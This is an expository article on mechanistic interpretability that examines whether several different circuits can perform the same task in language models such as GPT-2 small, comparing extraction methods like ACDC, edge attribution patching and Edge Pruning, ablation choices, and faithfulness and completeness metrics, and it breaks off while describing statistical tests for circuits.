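# Whether several different circuits can perform the same task in a language model, and how to compare them

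## What a circuit is, and the observation that there can be several

In neural network research, a circuit is a small part of a trained network that reproduces the network's behaviour on one task when researchers disable the rest. The idea is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine a model's internal calculations to work out what algorithm produces its outputs. They have found circuits in language models for tasks such as completing a sentence with the right name or continuing a sequence of months. Most of this work uses small models, especially GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

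Researchers who extract a circuit for the same task more than once, using a different method or different example sentences, often get different circuits that score about equally well. Papers nonetheless usually refer to "the" circuit for a task. If a model has several circuits for one task, a diagram of one of them explains less than it seemed to, and how much less depends on how the circuits differ.

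### Heads, MLPs and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each token enters as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers. Circuit research still relies on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

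On their account, every token position has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each component of the model reads the current sum, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The stream does no processing of its own. Information that one component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. To update a position, a head computes a query there, and it computes a key and a value at that position and each earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines how strongly the head "attends" to each position, meaning how much information it takes from there, and the value is the information it takes. Other components can therefore influence where a head attends without changing what it copies, or the reverse. An MLP (multi-layer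 perceptron) is the feed-forward block in each layer, and it transforms the information at each position without moving it between positions.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Researchers write heads as layer.head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the sum that the model turns into logits is simply:

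final stream = embedding + outputs of all 144 heads + outputs of all 12 MLPs

The input to each component is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. A head in layer 9 thus reads directly from a head in layer 2, even though six layers lie between them. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph. Its nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the input and the output, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output.

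Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Each attention head reads the residual stream separately for its query, key and value, so each earlier component has three edges into it. There are 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, each with 144 pairs of heads, and three edges per pair of heads gives 28,512 edges between heads. Another 3,744 edges connect heads with MLPs or with the input, 78 run into MLPs from the input or from earlier MLPs, and 157 run into the output.

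A circuit is a selection from these edges, usually a very small one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran the search algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* on a task where GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The algorithm kept 68 of the 32,491 edges. There are 2 to the power 32,491 possible selections, a number with almost ten thousand digits, so no search tries more than a tiny fraction of them.

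Researchers have to choose how detailed to make the graph, and Conmy and colleagues describe this choice as a separate step. They note that some researchers treat a whole head as one node, some split it by query, key and value or by token position, and some go down to single neurons. Two circuits drawn at different levels of detail cannot be compared edge by edge.

### Ablation and patching

To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its signal with something uninformative, and see how the output changes. Zero ablation replaces the signal with zeros, which is easy but arbitrary, since zero is not a special value for the components downstream. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of inputs, which removes whatever varies between inputs and keeps the rest. However, the average may be a value that the model never produces. *A Practical Review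 of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of activations (a component's internal values) that lie on a circle, where the mean falls in the empty centre. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the component's actual value on another input.

The choice of replacement has large effects. Li and Janson point out that a replacement can do harm both by deleting information and by inserting false information that disrupts later components. For each component of GPT-2 small, they searched for the constant that did the least harm on a name-completion task. With that constant, removing the median component did 11% as much damage as with zero ablation, 33% as much as with mean ablation and 18% as much as with resampling. Much of a component's importance, as measured by the standard methods, apparently comes from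 the false information they insert.

Activation patching is related to ablation but more targeted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting the output of one MLP with the stored Louvre value. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that MLP carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Repeating this for every MLP shows which ones carry that information. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the method does not detect components that deal only with the language or with the kind of fact. Researchers can also patch a single edge, so that only one downstream component receives the stored value,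 which is called path patching.

The direction of the patch matters too. Putting corrupted values into a normal run ("noising") shows which components are necessary, while putting normal values into a corrupted run ("denoising") shows which are sufficient. Suppose component C works if it receives a signal from either A or B. Noising only one of them changes nothing, because C still receives the other's signal. A researcher who only noised components one by one would conclude that neither A nor B matters. If C needs both signals, denoising A and B one at a time would miss them instead.

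To test a whole circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it at once and measures how close the output stays to that of the full model. This closeness is called the circuit's faithfulness.

### The standard example

Most of the evidence about multiple circuits concerns one task, called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) manually identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. They measured performance by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the full model's logit difference averaged 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

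The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. These are its main classes of heads and what they do on the example sentence.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
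| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that record to attend to "went", and deliver the same kind of signal as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up the signal from the second "John" and steer the name-mover heads away from that name (S stands for subject) |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |

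The best evidence for this account comes from changing the outputs of the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues found that these heads pass on two signals, which name to avoid and which position to avoid. When they replaced the heads' outputs with ones from sentences in which both signals were reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal.

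The full circuit has 26 heads. Besides the 13 in the table, it includes three less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads, two heads that push against the right answer, and eight backup heads that take over when the name-movers are ablated. With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. The MLPs stayed on throughout, and the model can't do the task when every MLP after the first layer is knocked out. "The IOI circuit" therefore describes only the role of attention heads and assumes working MLPs.

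Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit as a baseline, made up of just the 13 heads in the table. Its shortfall was 0.1. The paper that introduced the standard circuit therefore also contained a second one, half the size, that scored at least as well. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because, in most of their tests, it behaved more like the full model when they knocked out further heads in both the circuit and the model. They also noted that they had picked the eight backup heads with an arbitrary cut-off, and that the exact choice made little difference.

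### A remark in an appendix

The general observation that one task can have several circuits appeared a year later, in a paper mainly about a different question. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied whether language models reuse the same components for similar sequences, namely numerals ("1 2 3"), number words and months. They removed components from GPT-2 small one at a time, keeping only those whose removal pushed performance below 80% of the full model's, and compared the remaining components across the three tasks.

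The paper's appendix on the experimental set-up reports "multiple circuits, with slight variations between them," that perform similarly on the same task. It also says that important heads appear in most of these circuits "regardless of the method, metric or dataset choices". The paper therefore focuses on the "big picture" of scores and leading heads, and gives less weight to exact differences in score or to minor heads.

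This is a working researcher's remark, and no dedicated experiment supports it. The passage does not give the number of circuits, the methods and metrics that Lan and colleagues tried, or the size of the variations. The remark is still believable, given what Wang and colleagues had found with their baseline. The pruning procedure may partly explain why some heads recur. With the threshold at 80%, a head whose removal alone lowers performance by more than a fifth will remain under most pruning orders, unless another head can make up for the loss. Lan and colleagues make this point in a footnote.

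"Slight variations" now looks like an understatement. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. They report two for IOI in GPT-2 that both get every example right while sharing 4.1% of their combined edges. They argue that most earlier work implicitly assumed that each task has a unique or nearly unique mechanism. A handful of interchangeable minor heads would be more or less compatible with that assumption, but two nearly separate sets of edges are much harder to reconcile with it. Whether those sets amount to two mechanisms depends on what "different" means.

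### Three senses of "the same circuit"

One way to compare two circuits is to check whether they contain the same parts. Within a single model, this means counting shared heads or edges, since head 9.6, for example, is the same head with the same weights in both circuits. The comparison makes little sense between models because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out. There is no reason to expect head 9.6 to have the same role in two models, even if both learned from the same data.

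Two circuits with similar scores may still give different outputs. If each gets 90% of sentences right, they may fail on different sentences, and a faithfulness figure averaged over a dataset would not show this. Even if two circuits gave the same output on every sentence tested, that would be limited evidence that they use the same algorithm. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) calls sameness of output the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, because for any finite set of inputs, infinitely many algorithms produce the same results.

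Whether the two circuits carry out the same computation can depend on how detailed the description is. For example, one simplified IOI circuit might detect the repeated "John" only through duplicate-token heads, and another only through previous-token and induction heads. Both find the repeated name, suppress it, and copy the other name, so they are the same at that level of description. They differ in how they find the repeated name, because the first looks for an earlier copy of the current token, while the second looks for a token that follows an earlier copy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalizes a version of this question, which is how to detect whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either, but it compares whole models rather than circuits inside one.

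Circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, a family of open models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges. But edges specific to one frequency group also helped on the others, and the internal signals were interchangeable between groups, so the paper found no reliable evidence that the model was computing anything different.

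## Extracting a circuit, and the choices that change which one comes out

No extraction method can test every combination of edges, so each uses a shortcut to decide which to keep. When two parts of a model do nearly the same job, the shortcut often determines which one the circuit includes. Two researchers can therefore publish different circuits for the same task because of a setting neither considered.

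### Removing parts one at a time

The simplest method is iterative pruning with a performance floor, which Lan and colleagues set at 80% of the full model's score. The researcher tests each component with the earlier removals still in place.

The order of removal is the arbitrary choice here. Suppose heads A and B supply the same signal, and one copy is enough. Whichever head is tested first can be removed without hurting performance, and the other then has to stay. Early removals also use up the 20% allowance, so a component tested late may stay only because little of the allowance is left.

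ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm from Conmy and colleagues, prunes edges instead of components. It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it tries removing the incoming edges one by one, replacing the signal on an edge with its value on a corrupted prompt, a version of the prompt that lacks the feature under study. An edge goes for good if

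D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph so far, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. D is the KL divergence, which measures how far H's output probabilities are from G's, averaged over the prompts. It is zero when those probabilities are identical.

This rule limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small four-layer model, using the task of filling in the right variable name in a Python function's documentation. These are the circuits they got with different settings.

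| What ACDC optimized | Threshold | Replacement signal | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (full model) | – | – | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| KL divergence | 0.005 | corrupted prompt | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| KL divergence | 0.095 | corrupted prompt | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Logit difference | 0.067 | corrupted prompt | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Logit difference | 0.067 | zero | 177 | 3.35 | −2.9 |

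The 34-edge circuit has a negative logit difference, so on average it gives a wrong variable name a higher logit than the right one. ACDC removed 1,343 edges to produce this circuit. Each removal worsened ACDC's metric by less than 0.001 on average, but the small changes added up. Oddly, this circuit also most resembles the one other researchers had worked out by hand, which scored about as badly. Head 1.2 is missing from the 34-edge circuit but appears in the 258-edge and 98-edge circuits, so whether it counts as part of the circuit depends on the settings.

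Zero ablation did much worse than corrupted prompts on this task. But on two tiny transformers that researchers had built from known programs, ACDC recovered the exact circuit with zero ablation, at any threshold, and did poorly with corrupted inputs. No replacement signal seems to be best in every case.

ACDC also needs an order for visiting the edges into a component. By default it goes from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. The head numbering is arbitrary, but the order can affect the results. In a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they visited the lowest-numbered heads first.

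They also built a toy model in which an MLP responds if either of two heads is active. ACDC removed whichever head it visited first and kept the other. With a fixed order, every rerun would keep the same head and miss the other half of the mechanism.

### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, avoids this by estimating all the effects together. In Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the score of an edge e is

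score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

Each edge's score is the product of two factors. The first is the change in the edge's signal between the normal and the corrupted prompt, and the second is the gradient, the rate at which the task metric L changes with that signal. The score equals the effect of patching the edge if that effect is linear in the change in signal. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The researcher averages the scores over many pairs of prompts and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

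The straight-line assumption is often wrong. On the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the measured effects of patching each edge and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). In the outliers they examined, the effect levelled off as the signal moved towards its corrupted value, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect. EAP still matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC did in most of their comparisons. EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric, because KL divergence is at its minimum when the model is intact, which makes all the gradients zero. Standard ACDC often does use it, so an EAP circuit and a standard ACDC circuit may differ partly because of the metric.

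EAP scores each edge with all the others intact, so it has no visiting order, but it has a different problem with redundancy. In the toy model with two interchangeable heads, a small change to either head has no effect on the output, so both would score zero and EAP would leave both out of the circuit.

A variant called EAP-IG, for integrated gradients, deals with the curvature by measuring the gradient at several points. It moves the input in K small steps from the corrupted prompt to the normal one (through blends of their embeddings). Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, write its score for a single activation a as

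EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_{K−1}) / K

where a_k is the activation after k steps and g_k is the gradient there. An edge's score is the sum over the activations it carries.

With both versions, the circuit depends on the prompts averaged over and on k, the number of edges kept. The scores have no natural cut-off. If the edges ranked 195th to 205th have nearly equal scores, replacing a few prompts can change which of them are included in a 200-edge circuit.

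### Learning a mask

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, argue that ACDC's step-by-step search handles interactions between edges poorly, and that EAP scores each edge without considering which other edges are present. Their method, Edge Pruning, selects all the edges at once. It keeps the model's weights fixed and gives each edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the next component receives the edge's normal signal, at 0 it receives the signal from the corrupted prompt, and in between it receives a blend. Training adjusts the masks to bring the circuit's output close to the full model's while removing a target share of the edges. At the end, every mask becomes 0 or 1.

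Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small for a version of IOI with several sentence templates. Circuits from the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many edges to reach the same faithfulness. A large circuit from one method may therefore contain many edges that a circuit from another method would not need.

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed may select different edges, because the starting masks, the order of the prompts and the sampling of mask values can all be random, depending on the implementation. The choice of loss function also affects which circuit comes out, because the loss defines what counts as a good circuit. Edge Pruning uses a loss that favors matching the full model's output, including its mistakes, while a loss based on the correct answer would favor a circuit that is right where the model is wrong.

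DiscoGP, a related method, learns masks over the model's weights as well as its edges. It looks for a "sheaf", a circuit that can still perform the task when everything outside it is set to zero. Edge Pruning instead replaces the removed edges with activations from a corrupted prompt. These still supply whatever the corrupted prompt shares with the normal one, so the circuit needs only the edges that carry the difference. A sheaf meets a stricter requirement because it must supply the shared information too. For this reason alone, the two methods could return quite different edges even if the model had only one mechanism.

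### When only the prompts change

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much EAP-IG circuits vary when only the data changes. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than (the "1517 to 15" task), and subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

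Their main test is the bootstrap. They drew a new dataset from the original at random, with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others (typically a bit over a third) not at all. They did this 100 times and reran the whole extraction each time. They then compared every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. They also recorded the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

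The Jaccard index averaged 0.561 and the circuit error averaged 0.440, though these averages combine very different cases. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges.

| Model | Task | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.21 |
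| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IOI | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Subject-verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The perfect score in the second row comes from a circuit with a single edge, which leaves little room for variation. Without that row, the average index would be 0.50. In four of the other rows, the circuits disagree with the model on about two thirds or more of the prompts. These are poor circuits, so variation among them is weak evidence about whether a model has several good ones.

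The rows with low error are more useful. For IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG typically kept about 20 edges, so an index of 0.67 means two such circuits share about 16. The Greater-Than circuits in the Llama models were less accurate but still matched the model on about four fifths of the prompts, and they overlapped much less with each other.

The variation comes partly from the model and partly from the method. Méloux and colleagues also patched each edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, on two of the tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, so the same edge can matter much more for some prompts than for others. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

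Surprisingly, the circuits were more stable when Méloux and colleagues generated fresh datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799) than when they resampled the original data. They take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. That may be right, but the datasets may also have differed in some way other than resampling. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error was 0.66 with resampled prompts and 0.15 with fresh ones, and resampling alone seems unlikely to cause such a gap.

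Changing the method's settings while keeping the data fixed had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues extracted Greater-Than circuits from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven variants of EAP and EAP-IG, which differed in how they estimated the scores, how they combined them across prompts and what they used as a replacement signal. Six of the seven circuits had nearly the same error (0.19 or 0.20) but contained different edges. The Jaccard index between one of these six, used as the reference, and each of the other five ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. The smallest circuit had 10 edges and shared only three of them with the reference circuit, which had 28.

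### More data, better scores and separate templates

If the variation is partly sampling noise, more data should reduce it. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Through Circuits* that it does in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. They adapted ACDC to images and made corrupted inputs by cutting the object out of a photograph and filling in the background. For each class of object, they extracted 20 circuits from sets of 8 images, then repeated this with sets of 16, 32, 64 and 128. The overlap between circuits for the same class rose with each increase in set size.

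Even with 128 images, the Jaccard index was only 0.6 to 0.8. About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class, and edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to real redundancy in the model. This is plausible, but 128 images is a small sample, and the trend suggests that some of the variation is noise.

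Better scores could help too. Wu and colleagues propose a method called CEAP (conductance-based EAP), which uses the same gradients as EAP-IG but weights them differently:

CEAP score = g_0 (a_1 − a_0) + g_1 (a_2 − a_1) + … + g_{K−1} (a_K − a_{K−1})

EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step the same weight, as if the activation moved evenly from start to finish. CEAP instead multiplies each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step.

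An example based on their proof shows how EAP-IG can rank two activations in the wrong order. Suppose the first activation moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the metric changes by the same amount in the first and third steps but doesn't change in the second. The activation's true effect is 2/3, but EAP-IG multiplies the total movement (5/3) by the average gradient (2/3) and gets 10/9. The second activation moves by 1 in every step, with a constant gradient of 1/3. Its true effect is 1, and EAP-IG scores it at 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the weaker activation first, while CEAP scores both correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a simple sum of separate branches. The proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking in language models, which also combine signals in more complicated ways.

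They tested CEAP on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, with the same three tasks. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four sets of 1,000, extracted a circuit from each set and computed the Jaccard index for each of the six pairs of circuits. Across circuit sizes, CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. Faithfulness was comparable, with no consistent advantage for CEAP.

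Wu and colleagues ran these tests separately for each sentence template because they had found that a model can use different circuits for different templates. They extracted one circuit per prompt from GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, at a size where the circuits were reasonably faithful on average. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between groups. Averaging over all the templates would blend the two groups into a circuit that may not describe either.

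In a single pair of sentences picked as an illustration, they ran one sentence through the circuit extracted from the other, which used a different template. The full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, and the sentence's own circuit gave it one 0.07 higher, but the borrowed circuit put the wrong form ahead by 0.22. Bhaskar and colleagues found that circuits transferred better in Code Llama-13B, a much larger model, on true-or-false logic puzzles. They extracted one circuit from prompts with instructions and another from prompts with worked examples. The two shared 62.7% of the smaller circuit's edges, and each performed well on the other's prompts.

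The finding about templates seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues measured for paraphrased prompts. However, they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts. They also didn't paraphrase the sentences in the subject-verb task, where Wu and colleagues illustrate the split most clearly.

### What to check before calling two circuits different

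A researcher who finds two different circuits first needs to know how much the method's circuits vary when the settings stay the same. Repeating the extraction many times, with prompts resampled from a single template, measures this variation. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In their bootstrap tests, only the one-edge circuit reaches that threshold.

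The overlap between circuits found with different prompts gives a baseline for the comparison. If EAP-IG circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small have an average index of 0.67 when only the prompts change, an index of 0.65 between two of them isn't evidence of a second mechanism. The 4.1% overlap that Chen and colleagues report is far lower, but they used a different method, which needs its own baseline. The circuits should also be about the same size, since a 10-edge circuit can't have an index above 0.36 with a 28-edge one.

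The next step is to change one setting at a time. For node pruning and ACDC, the settings are the order and the floor or threshold. For EAP and its variants, they are the number of edges and the way of estimating and averaging the scores. For learned masks, they are the random seed and the loss. A usable record includes these settings along with the exact prompts and their corrupted versions, the replacement signal, the metric and the level of detail of the graph. With scoring methods, saving the scores of all the edges is also useful, because an edge missing from one circuit may have fallen just below the cut-off.

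A circuit that comes out the same every time may not be the only one that can perform the task. If two edges are interchangeable but one scores slightly higher, then with a large enough dataset the method will pick the higher-scoring edge in every run and never the other.

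## Judging whether two circuits perform equally well

Two circuits can score the same on one metric and very differently on another, so whether a model has several equally good circuits depends on which metric researchers use. It also depends on how they disable the rest of the model.

### The scores

Most faithfulness scores start from the logit difference. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this formula:

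faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the average logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for IOI comes from a simpler version without the m(empty) terms. The score is above 1 when the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the model does.

Task accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer. KL divergence takes every possible next token into account:

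KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's.

Suppose that a model can continue the IOI sentence with only three words, and that the empty circuit has a logit difference of zero.

| | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Probability of "John" | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
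| Probability of "the" | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Logit difference | 3.00 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Faithfulness | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

Both circuits score "Mary" above "John" by the same margin, so they tie on accuracy and logit difference. But a researcher who looks only at the two names would miss that circuit B would continue with "the" and that its KL divergence is over 20 times as large as circuit A's.

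These scores measure what a circuit can do alone. Completeness is about whether it contains everything the model uses for the task. To test it, researchers ablate the circuit and check whether the complement fails. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, turn this into a score named "kill":

kill = (m(model) − m(complement)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

If ablating circuit A lowers the model's logit difference from 3.0 to 0.3, circuit A's kill score is 0.9. If ablating circuit B lowers the difference only to 2.1, circuit B's score is 0.3.

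*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes circuits as both necessary and sufficient for a task. In a model with redundant parts, a circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. If either of two circuits can do the task alone, both have high faithfulness, but both have low kill because ablating one leaves the other working.

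The two scores can rank methods differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, which learns by ablating the circuit, with MAttr, which learns by ablating the complement. MAttr had better faithfulness in eight of 15 combinations of model and task, but theirs had the better kill score in twelve. Damage to components that many tasks need can also raise the kill score, so they report a second version that subtracts the average damage to other tasks.

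Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary edges. The importance of an edge e is

δ(e) = average of |score(circuit) − score(circuit without e)|

An edge with a δ near zero could go without much effect on the circuit's score.

### Tolerance, size and new prompts

Two circuits almost never get exactly the same score, so "equally well" needs a stated tolerance. Chen and colleagues count two circuits as faithful if each scores within ε of the full model. If ε is 5 points, two faithful circuits could still score 10 points apart, with one 5 points above the model and the other 5 points below.

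The tolerance also has to be larger than the noise in the faithfulness estimates. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures how much a circuit's estimated faithfulness can vary when only the test prompts change. In one case, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two estimates for the same circuit could differ by about 122 percentage points. The empty circuit scored almost as well as the full model in that case, and the faithfulness formula divides by the difference between those two scores. *Query Circuits* (2025) also reports that this kind of score is unstable on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

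Size matters because a researcher can usually raise a circuit's faithfulness score by adding edges, and the full model has perfect faithfulness by definition. If a 300-edge circuit and a 6,000-edge circuit have the same score, the smaller one is the better explanation. Researchers should also test circuits on new prompts, since an extraction method can select edges that happen to suit the prompts it used. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

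### How the type of ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation:

- how finely they divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether they ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- what they use as the replacement signal
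- whether they ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether they corrupt a normal run or restore a corrupted one
- whether they ablate the circuit or its complement

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

They then retested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The original score of 87% came from ablating whole heads at specific token positions, replacing their outputs with mean values. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores, with a median well above 100%. This is awkward because the original paper specified its circuit as a set of edges. Scores fell when they replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts instead of means, though the drop wasn't statistically significant for edges. Scores also fell when they ablated at every token position, and rose when they averaged over more prompts to compute the means.

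The order of the arithmetic also affected the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then took the ratio of the circuit's average to the model's. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the ratios is about 540%, because the model barely prefers one name over the other on the second prompt, which makes that prompt's ratio 1,000%.

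The circuit for the Python documentation task was sensitive too. Under edge ablation, it did much better when activations were replaced with their means than with values from corrupted prompts. Its score dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues restricted it to the token positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that its computation at other positions also matters.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, and therefore which circuit is best. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer built from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this edge's signal with its value on a corrupted prompt changes nothing, and the best circuit leaves the edge out. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so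 the best circuit has to include the edge. ACDC had seemed to do poorly on such models with corrupted prompts because its circuits were compared with the ones needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuits needed with corrupted prompts instead, ACDC's recovery was perfect.

The same applies to IOI. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that both predicts that a name comes next and chooses which name. Mean ablation over IOI prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only for the choice between names.

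Later results show that the choice of ablation can also change which circuit looks best. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored four kinds of IOI circuit from GPT-2 small with three replacement signals. One of these signals was a set of constants trained to keep the output close to the full model's.

| Circuit | Size | Mean | Corrupted prompt | Trained constants |
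|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuits are the furthest from the perfect score of 1 with mean ablation, but the closest with corrupted prompts, which Edge Pruning also uses during training. The EAP-IG circuit also has about 25 times as many edges as the Edge Pruning circuits.

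A comparison between two circuits should use the same ablation method for both, and preferably repeat the test with other methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports results for several ablation methods.

### Statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) developed three strict tests for a single circuit. A circuit passes a test if the test yields no significant evidence against it.

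The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The paper sets the tolerance so that the circuit should score higher than the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the scores of the remaining model are still statistically related to those of the full model. If they are, some information about the task remains outside the circuit.

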